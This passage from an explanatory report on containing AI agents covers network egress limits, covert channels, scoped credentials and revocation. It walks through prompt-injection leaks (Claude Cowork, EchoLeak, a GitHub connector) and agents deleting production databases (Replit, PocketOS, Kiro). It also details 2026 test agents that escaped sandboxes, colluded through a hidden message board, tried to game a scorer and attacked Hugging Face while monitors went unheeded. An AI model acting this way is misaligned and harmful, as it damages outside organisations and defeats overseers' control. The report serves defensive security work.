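The egress rule would have to block the connection automatically rather than let the employee decide. An employee who had already trusted the prompt might well have approved the connection too, just as most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

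After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on the company's internal Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text. An automatic egress block also covers agents that nobody realised were exposed.

### A leak through an approved domain

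An outside party disclosed a way to get files out of Claude Cowork even though it already had an allowlist of network destinations. The list had to include Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. In the disclosed case, a file in the user's folder contained planted instructions and a key to someone else's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

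The allowlist kept the agent away from other people's systems. Claude connected only to Anthropic, and nobody broke into any system. But the list did not keep the user's data in, because the domain that serves the model also stores files for any customer with an API key.

Anthropic came to see the allowlist as a grant of capabilities rather than a filter on destinations, because allowing a domain allows every function an agent can reach there. A developer who adds a code-hosting site so that an agent can download a library has also allowed uploads to any account on that site. When assessing a domain, it is therefore useful to ask what a stranger with an account there could receive. The company's good reputation is little help in answering that.

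To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that intercepts and reads traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so a request with an attacker's key fails. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, an agent with administrator control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

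SplitBench routes the agent's requests to the model differently, through a relay outside the agent's environment. The relay adds the provider's key, so the agent never holds it. By default, the relay forwards only requests to run the model. This blocks file storage on the provider's side and provider-run tools such as web search, whose traffic would bypass SplitBench's proxy.

Neither fix extends easily to the rest of an allowlist. Anthropic knows what a proper request to its own API looks like, but a developer who permits 50 other services would need a similar rule for each. The proxy would also have to decrypt the traffic to apply those rules, which would let it read everything the agent sends, including passwords. Wang and Zheng's sandbox supports rules about the request type, host and path, but it can apply them to encrypted traffic only if the programs inside trust a certificate that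 allows this inspection. As a compromise, GitHub lets administrators permit one part of a site, such as a single project's packages, instead of the whole domain.

### Leaks without code execution

An assistant can leak data even if it never runs a command. In June 2025, the security startup Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that an attacker could expose internal emails, spreadsheets and chats by emailing the user, who didn't have to click on anything.

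Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said no customers were affected. The fix took five months, partly because the company found further problems after its first attempt. A year later, researchers disclosed another Copilot flaw that could expose emails, stored files and one-time login codes, this time after one click. Filters might have struggled to catch the malicious link because it was on a Microsoft domain, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026).

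Network limits have to cover the agent's own web traffic, including pages it opens and images it loads in the background, because a sandbox around its commands can't prevent leaks through that traffic. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can carry private data, because requesting it sends the full address to the site. A list of trusted sites doesn't solve this, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end at an attacker's.

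OpenAI therefore checks the exact address. A separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, records addresses it finds on the public web, and the agent can open these automatically. An address newly made up to include a user's medical history won't be in the record, so the agent has to find another source or the user has to approve the link. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the user may see the information before it is sent. Users can judge this more easily than a shell command, but they still have to pay attention.

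Claude's chat product uses a similar rule. Its tool for reading web pages opens only exact addresses that the user typed or its search tool returned. Willison (2026), who had admired this design, reported in July 2026 that a researcher named Ayush Paul had found a hole in it. A rule about addresses is much narrower than a rule about domains, but every detail of it still has to be right.

In OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI introduced the mode for business customers in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. The company says most people don't need it.

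According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be out of date or missing when the mode is on, and ChatGPT can't download files for analysis or use its agent and deep research features. Planted text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer, because the mode only tries to stop data from being sent out. Apps can still leak data. Where an administrator has enabled an app that can post or share things, OpenAI advises against allowing those actions unless only trusted people can see the result.

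### The cost to agents that need packages and documentation

Cutting off the network hinders an agent that builds software much more than one that edits a report. A typical program depends on packages from public registries, and the agent may need to read the documentation for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI and GitHub both reduce this problem by separating preparation from the work itself.

In Codex's cloud version, setup scripts run with full internet access and install what the project needs. The agent then runs with the internet off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. This works well if the user knows in advance which packages the job requires. But packages run their own code during installation, and until the limit takes effect, a malicious one could send out whatever it can read. Wang and Zheng's sandbox can make a similar switch in the middle of a job, allowing network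 access while a package installs and removing it when the tests start.

Users who leave internet access on can choose a ready-made list of common sources, which saves some trial and error. OpenAI's list has about 70 domains. Many are package registries, but the list also includes GitHub, Google and Microsoft's Azure cloud, where anyone can open an account. By Anthropic's reasoning, this list gives an agent a very large number of functions. OpenAI also lets users restrict requests to the types that normally only read data. This blocks most ordinary uploads, but an agent can still send data out in the address of a read request. GitHub's default list for Copilot also covers package registries, for more than ten programming languages.

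Houlamy and colleagues' results suggest that restricting agents to a well-chosen list of domains has little effect on their success rate or speed. They had two agents attempt the same 180 coding tasks in the original benchmarks and in SplitBench, which limits each task to the domains it needs and turns off the model provider's web search. Over two runs, the agents passed 525 of 718 attempts (73%) in the original benchmarks and 517 (72%) in SplitBench. The median attempt took five seconds longer in SplitBench for one agent and one second longer for the other.

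These tasks make the allowlist look better than it is, because benchmark tasks are mostly self-contained and someone had already worked out which domains each one needs. A research assistant can't list its sources before it has searched for them. OpenAI found that strict lists can also produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them, which would bring back the weaknesses of approval prompts. For an assistant that has to browse widely, checking exact addresses is probably a better compromise than a short list of domains.

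### Lampson's confinement problem

Any agent that must communicate can misuse the channel it communicates through. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described this difficulty on shared computers. A customer must give confidential data to a program that somebody else wrote, such as a tax calculator, but wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to its owner. Lampson pointed out that a leak, unlike a wrong result, usually leaves the customer no evidence.

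Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

- **Storage.** The program writes the data to a file that its owner can read later.
- **Legitimate channels.** The program hides the data in something it is supposed to send. Lampson's example is the bill, which the owner has to receive. If the amount can be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, it can carry ten bits of the customer's data.
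- **Covert channels.** The program uses something that nobody intended as a means of communication. For instance, it can work the computer harder at some moments than at others, and another program can read the pattern from how slowly the machine responds.

Forbidding a program to call any other program would stop it from leaking, but Lampson judged this rule "quite impractical". To prevent leaks through the bill, the customer can work out the amount and let the owner only accept or reject it. For covert channels, Lampson suggested limiting how much information they can carry, which is easier than closing them. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that computer systems could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seemed to impose an unreasonable penalty.

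An agent can leak data through all three kinds of channel, by leaving it in a shared folder, putting it in a search query or a code comment, or encoding it in the timing of harmless requests. An allowlist closes most routes to unknown addresses. But it leaves the legitimate channels to permitted services open, as the Cowork leak showed, and it does not stop leaks through timing.

### Whether partial limits are worth having

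Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel that could leak data in a system of even moderate complexity. If some channel always remains, egress limits may seem futile, because a determined attacker would eventually get the data out.

However, the size of the remaining channel matters a lot. If the only channel left carries ten bits a minute, a 1 GB customer database would take about 1,500 years to leak, and a 1 MB document about 18 months. With open access, either could leak in minutes. A channel that narrow protects data whose value lies in its bulk almost as well as having no channel at all.

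This argument fails for small secrets. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting how much information leaks doesn't limit the harm if the sender can choose what to leak. An ordinary program wouldn't single out the most damaging fact in a file, but a capable agent can. If the receiver already knows which question the signal answers, one bit may be enough. Whether a named patient has a particular disease is a single bit, and the channel in the example would carry it in six seconds.

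An attacker can use a covert channel only if they can observe its signal. Someone who plants text on a web page and waits for agents to read it usually can't measure how hard those agents' machines are working. Removing the easy channels therefore stops many attackers who would have succeeded with an ordinary upload, though it may not stop one who has access to the same cloud server.

Narrower egress also makes attempts easier to detect. When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the proposed code change with the address and the command responsible, so a developer can investigate if the address is unfamiliar. On an open network, the same request would be one of thousands of successful connections. Leaks through a permitted route are much harder to detect because, as Anthropic notes, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal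 Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) proposes a monitor for such routes. It marks sensitive values when they enter the agent's environment and looks for them on the way out. It also keeps a running total of how much hidden information the traffic could have carried, which limits leaks in encodings it can't recognise.

Lampson's problem matters much less for keeping an agent away from other people's systems. To break into a hospital's server, an agent has to send it requests and usually needs to see the replies, which it can't do by varying the load on its own machine. A filter that leaks a few bits a minute can therefore still be effective against attacks on outsiders, as long as no permitted service offers an indirect path to them.

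Limiting a channel's bandwidth protects passwords and keys least, because they are short. A 256-bit key would get through a channel limited to ten bits per minute in about 26 minutes. If that key lets an attacker log in to the customer database from their own computer, they might not need to extract the database through the slow channel.

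## Credentials and delegated authority

How much an attacker gains from a stolen credential depends on what it permits. A service usually decides whether to carry out a request by checking its credential. If an agent uses its user's own credential, the service treats the agent's requests as valid requests from that user, even when the agent has been hijacked or has made a mistake.

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment, and the deletion took nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had found a token for the company's cloud host, Railway, on the user's machine. Crane, the company's founder, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production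 Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the token was meant for routine work on web domains but could also delete production data.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side, which is that its software checked the token and carried out an AI agent's request as it would have for a deployment script. The request therefore required no break-in. Railway later recovered the data.

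### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program a "confused deputy" when it misuses authority on someone else's behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its system folder, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

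The compiler had authority both from its user and from its own licence to write in the system folder. It had no way to specify which authority the operating system should apply to which file. When the compiler tried to open a file by name, the system checked for any permission that would allow it. Permissions that apply automatically to whatever a program does are called ambient authority.

Adding checks to the compiler wouldn't have been a good fix. A rule that protected the billing file would have missed other sensitive files, and a ban on the whole folder would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare tried letting programs choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

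Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an object that identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user who can't write to the billing file has no capability for it to pass on.

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the same problem in an agent connected to a user's GitHub account with a token that covered both public and private projects. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues in a public project, where anyone can post. The agent followed instructions planted in one issue and copied information from the user's private projects into a public proposal for a code change. The person who posted the issue could not have read the private projects without the agent's access. A token for the public project alone would have prevented the leak.

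Capabilities help an agent less when its task needs both projects. The compiler's code would use the user's capability for the debugging output whatever the user typed, but an agent chooses which capability to use by interpreting text, so planted text can still affect the choice. Preventing that requires something like CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from before it permits a tool call.

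### A separate identity for the agent

Letting an agent act as its user takes no setup, and the agent can do anything the user might ask. But an administrator can't reliably tell from the service's log which actions were the agent's, and may have to lock out the user to stop the agent.

An agent with its own identity has only the permissions that someone has granted it. Claude Cowork partly takes this approach by giving each session's virtual machine its own limited token. Anthropic notes that revoking the token doesn't affect the user's credentials.

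A separate identity can also create a new confused deputy. Suppose a company gives a personnel assistant access to all 2,000 staff files so that it can help every manager. An employee who is allowed to see one file could then ask the assistant about a colleague's salary. To prevent this, the system should allow an action only if it falls within all three sets of permissions:

allowed actions = (user's permissions) ∩ (agent's permissions) ∩ (task's permissions)

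If a manager may read and edit the files of 12 people, the assistant may read any file but edit none, and the task concerns one person's holiday, then the assistant may read only that person's file. Anthropic leaves open whether agents should have their own identity or inherit their user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a blend.

### Scoped and short-lived tokens

A scoped token is a credential that allows only certain actions on certain resources. The lawyer's email assistant, for example, could use a token that lets it read messages and save drafts but not send anything. If the assistant follows planted instructions and tries to email the settlement offer to a stranger, the mail service rejects the request. The lawyer has to send every reply personally, which takes time but provides a chance to notice a wrong recipient.

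An expiry time limits how long a token works. If a company's agents create 20 tokens a day and each lasts 90 days, about 1,800 are valid at any time. If each lasts an hour, less than one is valid on average. Expiry is therefore a good defence against old keys left in files and logs, such as the long-lived key that the PocketOS agent found.

A short token lifetime does much less against an agent that misuses the token during its task. The PocketOS deletion would easily have fit within a one-minute lifetime. Short lifetimes can also be misleading, because many applications hold a longer-lived refresh token, which they use to get new access tokens as the old ones expire. An attacker who steals the refresh token can keep renewing access until someone revokes it.

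### Keys attached by a proxy

A developer can also keep the key away from the agent. Anthropic recommends that the agent send its requests, without the key, to a proxy outside its sandbox. The proxy adds the key and forwards each request, so a hijacked agent has no key to steal. SplitBench's relay does the same for requests to the model.

This proxy, like one that checks the contents of requests, has to decrypt the traffic, and some programs ignore proxy settings. Anthropic's alternative is a custom tool that passes the agent's request to a service outside the sandbox, which makes the authenticated call.

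Hiding a key from an agent prevents its theft but not its misuse. If a hijacked agent asks to delete every customer record, a simple proxy attaches the key to the request and the service deletes the records. The agent never learns the key, but it can use all of the key's permissions for as long as the proxy accepts its requests.

Misuse through a proxy is still better than a stolen key. A thief can use a stolen key from any computer until it expires or someone revokes it, whereas the owner can log, limit or stop misuse at the proxy. The proxy can be set to allow only certain kinds of request, and the key it holds can be scoped. The proxy should also block requests to create new keys, since the reply could give the agent a credential that works without the proxy.

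### What the credentials allowed

In each case below, the credential allowed more than the job appears to have needed. The last column is an inference from published accounts.

| Case | What the credential allowed | What the job needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capital One, 2019 | Reading files across the bank's cloud storage | Filtering web traffic |
| GitHub connector, May 2025 | Reading private projects and writing to public ones | Working on one public project |
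| Replit, July 2025 | Changing the live database | Changing a test copy |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Exporting customer records in bulk | Handling individual sales enquiries |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Changing a production system without a second approval | Making a repair that a colleague had approved |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Everything in the hosting account | Changing a test environment |

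The breach at Capital One, an American bank, showed the danger of broad cloud permissions well before agents were common. An intruder exploited a misconfigured firewall and obtained the credentials of its cloud role, which is a set of permissions that a cloud provider attaches to a program or person. The role could list and read the bank's stored files, including years of credit card applications. Capital One estimated that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The firewall flaw would have mattered much less if the role had been able to read only what a firewall needs. Cloud roles of this kind use temporary credentials, so expiry alone didn't prevent the loss.

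Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with the coding agent from Replit, a development platform. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but these instructions did not change the agent's database permissions. Lemkin hadn't realised that the test version and the live app shared a database. The agent said that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin recovered the data.

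Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the platform would automatically separate development and production databases. Replit now tells users how to check that their published app uses the managed production database and that nobody has manually added another database connection.

Amazon's cloud division had a service interruption in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and says that the event affected one cost-tracking service in one region. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader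 permissions than expected".

These accounts disagree more about who was to blame than about what happened. According to Gizmodo, Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but this time the agent reportedly had the same permissions as its operator and needed no approval. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with that role could have caused the same interruption, which is a reason to narrow the role regardless of who or what uses it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

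Salesloft Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites and connect to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that intruders stole the tokens for these connections and exported large amounts of data between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

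Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's finding that the thieves first entered its GitHub account, then took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. They didn't need to fool the chat agent, so a model that never followed planted instructions would not have stopped them. Because one supplier held tokens for so many customers, a single break-in exposed them all.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, which cut off access but couldn't recover the data. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that Salesloft's first alert asked customers to reconnect their accounts without telling them the tokens had been stolen. The intruders had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection, but the narrower access of these tokens helped. Larsen and colleagues found that they could open only the mail accounts users had specifically connected, not others in the same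 company.

### Revoking access during a task

Even a well-chosen permission can last too long. An agent may need to edit a second file for only ten minutes of a three-hour job, but it usually keeps that access until the job ends. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls this leftover permission "lingering authority" and describes PORTICO, a system that removes it.

PORTICO applies Hardy's idea to a coding agent's tools. Before the task starts, someone writes a contract that lists the initial permissions, the extra ones the agent may request, the events that end them, and actions that are always forbidden. In one example, an agent has to add a time limit to a program's network requests:

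1. The agent starts with access to one source file and its tests.
2. It requests access to a second source file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues a handle, a temporary capability that covers certain actions on that file.
3. The agent uses the handle to read and edit the file.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handle before the agent's next action.
5. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses. It may remember the file's name, but the name alone gives no access.

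The agent can't extend its access by claiming that the work is unfinished. Only trusted events can extend it, such as the result of a test that PORTICO itself ran or a decision by an authenticated person.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with common alternatives, mainly using Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small open model. The tests included 17 scenarios that tempted the agent with forbidden resources and 37 coding tasks that often required access beyond its initial permissions.

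| Setup | Runs with a forbidden action | Coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100% | 97% |
| Fixed allowlist | 82% | 97% |
| Coarse sandbox | 86% | 97% |
| PORTICO without extra permissions | 0% | 21% |
| PORTICO with temporary permissions | 0% | 87% |

The zero violation counts are limited evidence, because the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what counted as a violation. The completion figures are more informative. Initial permissions alone were far too narrow for most of the work, but adding temporary permissions recovered most of the lost completions.

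To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro built a version of PORTICO that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never removed them. In one test, both versions completed all ten runs. When the agent later tried to read a file again, the version without revocation allowed it every time, and PORTICO never did. In six further cases, planted text told the model to reuse an old permission to change files, alter version history or contact an outside server. All six attempts succeeded without revocation and none succeeded with it. Because these tests prompted the agent to reuse its access, they show that the mechanism works but not how often an agent would try this in practice.

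On 14 tasks in real software projects, every setup, including the one with full access, completed all the work without a forbidden action. In a further test, revoking permissions during the task reduced completion. PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs, compared with all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended access too early or provided no way to renew it, and some models didn't request it again.

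Losing a quarter of the runs is a large sacrifice for removing access to an ordinary source file. It is easier to justify for a production database, where one late mistake could do more harm than several unfinished tasks. However, PORTICO hasn't been tested on databases or online services, and its guarantees cover only actions that pass through it.

### Whether fine scoping is too laborious

Choosing exact permissions for every task would take a lot of work, and people often don't know what a task will need until it has started. PORTICO's results with initial permissions alone show how badly a poor guess can turn out. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two authors would write similar ones. But eight templates reproduced the right structure for 35 of 36 new contracts, which suggests that some of the work is repetitive enough to automate.

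However, coarse limits on access would have been enough in most of the cases above. Separating test data from live data would have prevented the Replit deletion. Limiting the token to one project would have prevented the GitHub leak, and giving the agent access only to the test environment would have protected PocketOS's database. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project or to one environment within it. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access.

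A platform can make such choices easier for all its customers. Replit separated the databases itself. Railway's MCP server asks users at login which projects an agent may access, and it issues short-lived tokens without storing them on the user's disk. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project if the user has granted access to that project, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection in saying that the server's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

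Hardy also expected capabilities to be a burden and feared they would fill most of the computer's storage. In practice, they replaced so many other mechanisms that the systems were usually smaller. But Hardy worked for the company behind KeyKOS, an operating system built on capabilities from the start, and warned that adding them to older designs sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. Agents mostly use services designed around user accounts, so they may not get the same savings.

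Coarse divisions are probably worth making everywhere, and finer ones for actions that are hard to reverse. Services can also make more actions reversible. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), customers now have 48 hours to undo a database deletion made through its API, as they already had for deletions made on its website. This protects even customers who chose the wrong token, although it can't reverse a theft.

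### Secrets and systems beyond the limit

A credential limit covers only the credentials that someone knows the agent has. Even if PocketOS had given its agent a token that worked only in the test environment, the agent could still have found the broader one on disk. Exposed credentials also contributed to the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An attacker can also supply a credential, as in the Cowork leak, where the planted instructions included a key to the attacker's own account.

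The data that a token with narrow permissions can read may contain keys to other systems. The Salesloft intruders searched the stolen customer records for passwords and cloud keys, and Larsen and colleagues believe collecting these was the main aim. A token that can only read support messages may therefore give an intruder access to a company's cloud account, if a customer once pasted a key into a message. Removing secrets from stored data and replacing any key that has appeared there both reduce this risk.

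Some harmful actions need no credential, such as deleting local files or misusing an internal service that trusts every machine on the company network. An agent with strong hacking skills may also find a flaw that lets it bypass a service's login. Narrowing the agent's tokens prevents none of this, so containment depends on file limits, network limits and process isolation.

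## What failed and what held in the 2026 test-environment breaches

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had attacked real organisations. AI developers run these tests to learn how well a new model can break into computers. The agent usually has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The agents attacked the organisations because they were trying to complete their tests, not because an attacker had hijacked them.

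The testers had turned off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with a cyberattack, so they could measure its full ability. Containment therefore depended mostly on the limits around the agents.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents or runs involved | About 700 agents | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents found an indirect path | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
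| Isolation from the host machine | Agents broke it | No agent attacked it | No agent attacked it |
| Worst result | Control of parts of Hugging Face's systems | Stolen credentials, copied user data and deleted records | Attempts on real people and projects, which failed |
| How the tester found out | An alert, after it had missed earlier warnings | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | An alert about unusual traffic |

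### OpenAI's sandbox and network controls

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks that require an agent to find and exploit a software flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report, its research containers gave agents tools such as a shell and Python. Limits on tools therefore restricted the agents very little, which is hard to avoid in a hacking test, so containment depended mainly on process isolation and network limits.

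The agents had no direct internet access. They had to get software packages from a server inside OpenAI's research network, and that server could connect to the internet to fetch them.

On 9 July, an agent running an unreleased research model gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox. A second agent independently did the same that night. It then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. OpenAI ran those controls separately from the sandbox, so they kept working after the agent had taken over the machine.

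The agent still got out, by exploiting flaws that made the package server send requests on the agent's behalf. Other agents had reached the internet through the same server on 8 July, before either of these takeovers. A stronger sandbox would not have contained the agents while they could reach that server.

### The shared credential

Many of OpenAI's research agents used the same credential for the package server. In May, during training runs, some of them began leaving files there with requests for missing material, and other agents found the files and added their own. The shared credential let them do this without exploiting a security flaw. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but they were communicating through what Lampson called a storage channel. In late June, agents also found a flaw that let them turn the shared credential into an administrator's.

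METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. They counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board, and found that 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

A message board makes containment much harder, because one agent that finds a way out can share it with all the others. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one of them finds it is then about 70%. An average of 1.2 agents would get out if they couldn't communicate, but if they can, one success may be enough for all 1,200 to get out.

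### Missed warnings and a partial repair

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the July security incident didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The monitoring had led responders to the right test and server, but nobody acted on the findings.

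On 4 July, the agents' traffic made the package server unavailable. While restoring it, responders found that agents had gained administrator control, and OpenAI took the server offline. The company then rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaw that had produced the administrator's credential. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

Just after midnight on 8 July, an agent reached the internet through the rebuilt server. Later that day, agents set up a new message board, this time without needing a credential. OpenAI had repaired the known flaw and withdrawn the credential, but the agents could still reach a complicated server with internet access, so they only had to find another flaw in it.

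### From exposed credentials to Hugging Face's servers

Some agents inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have material related to their tests. By then most of them already knew how to produce the flags by cheating. METR and Redwood concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could make their answers look legitimate. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found the flag.

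On 10 July, one agent found 14 working credentials for ordinary users' Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The credentials allowed uploads to the site but gave no access to the company's internal systems.

The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing software by uploading malicious datasets, which caused the company's servers to disclose secrets and then run the agents' commands. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 production workers (the servers that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to having administrator and host-level access across several server clusters in under 13 hours.

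Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and found its published software clean. The known damage was therefore mostly theft and unauthorised control. Agents did change one private code repository and open a pull request there, but nobody merged it.

One narrow credential worked as intended. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol took a temporary token from a compromised worker. The token let it read information about that machine and its workload. When the agent tried to list the wider cluster or read its stored secrets, the system denied the requests.

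This blocked only one agent's route. Another agent used a different credential, obtained from a compromised worker, to reach the tool that managed access to Hugging Face's clusters.

The agents also used stolen credentials to get past one of Hugging Face's network limits. The company protected its code repositories with a private network, and the agents found a key that let them join it.

Isolation held up better at a third company, the cloud computing service Modal. One agent took control of a Modal customer's application because it was open to anyone and had an exploitable flaw. Modal says that its own platform and the isolation between customers were not compromised. But that isolation did not protect outsiders, because the customer's container had internet access and the agents could use it as a base for attacking Hugging Face.

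### How the two companies detected the agents

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It uses language models to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals led its staff to the compromise. They then used other models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The safety filters on commercial models blocked the attack data because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

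When the company disclosed the breach on 16 July, it didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

An alert can reduce the damage only if a person or an automated system stops the agent quickly. On 19 July, OpenAI's own alert flagged unusual use of credentials inside its research network, where agents were carrying out a separate intrusion. After the alert, the agents read 956 stored secrets and escaped from a container through a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert.

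On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server in its evidence. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility the next day.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI knew what these agents had done when it improved the monitors.

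### OpenAI's repairs and new architecture

The repairs after 19 July went much further than those at the start of the month:

1. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs and began to disable the test. In the first hours of 20 July, it shut down six workloads the agents had created, disabled 311 package repositories they had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts.
2. On the same day, it blocked ExploitGym from running at all, sharply reduced outgoing traffic from the research containers and required every workload in them to run in a microVM. At first, these workloads had no outbound network access.
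3. It blocked the research containers from using the package server, and later removed the server from that environment altogether.
4. By 23 July, it had shut down the known workloads that used the research model's family and locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack.

At the start of July, OpenAI had restored the package server after fixing the known flaw. This time it removed the indirect path, which also protected against undiscovered flaws in the server.

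The company designed its new architecture on the assumption that agents may take over a workload, a supporting service or a whole machine. It runs high-risk code in virtual machines and applies separate network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. Technical controls are meant to prevent a compromised workload from changing its own network boundary.

OpenAI does not allow high-risk workloads to reach the internet, either directly or through another service. If a task needs web content, the workload can get it only from a service that supplies cached copies. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services these workloads can still reach. This addresses the package-server problem more directly than microVMs do.

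OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all tool-using training and tests that involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default that the on-call staff seem to have followed in June, when the test would continue unless they had a reason to stop it.

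OpenAI paused some of its training to make these changes, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Some of the architecture was also unfinished, so more is known about its design than about how well it works.

### Anthropic's open network

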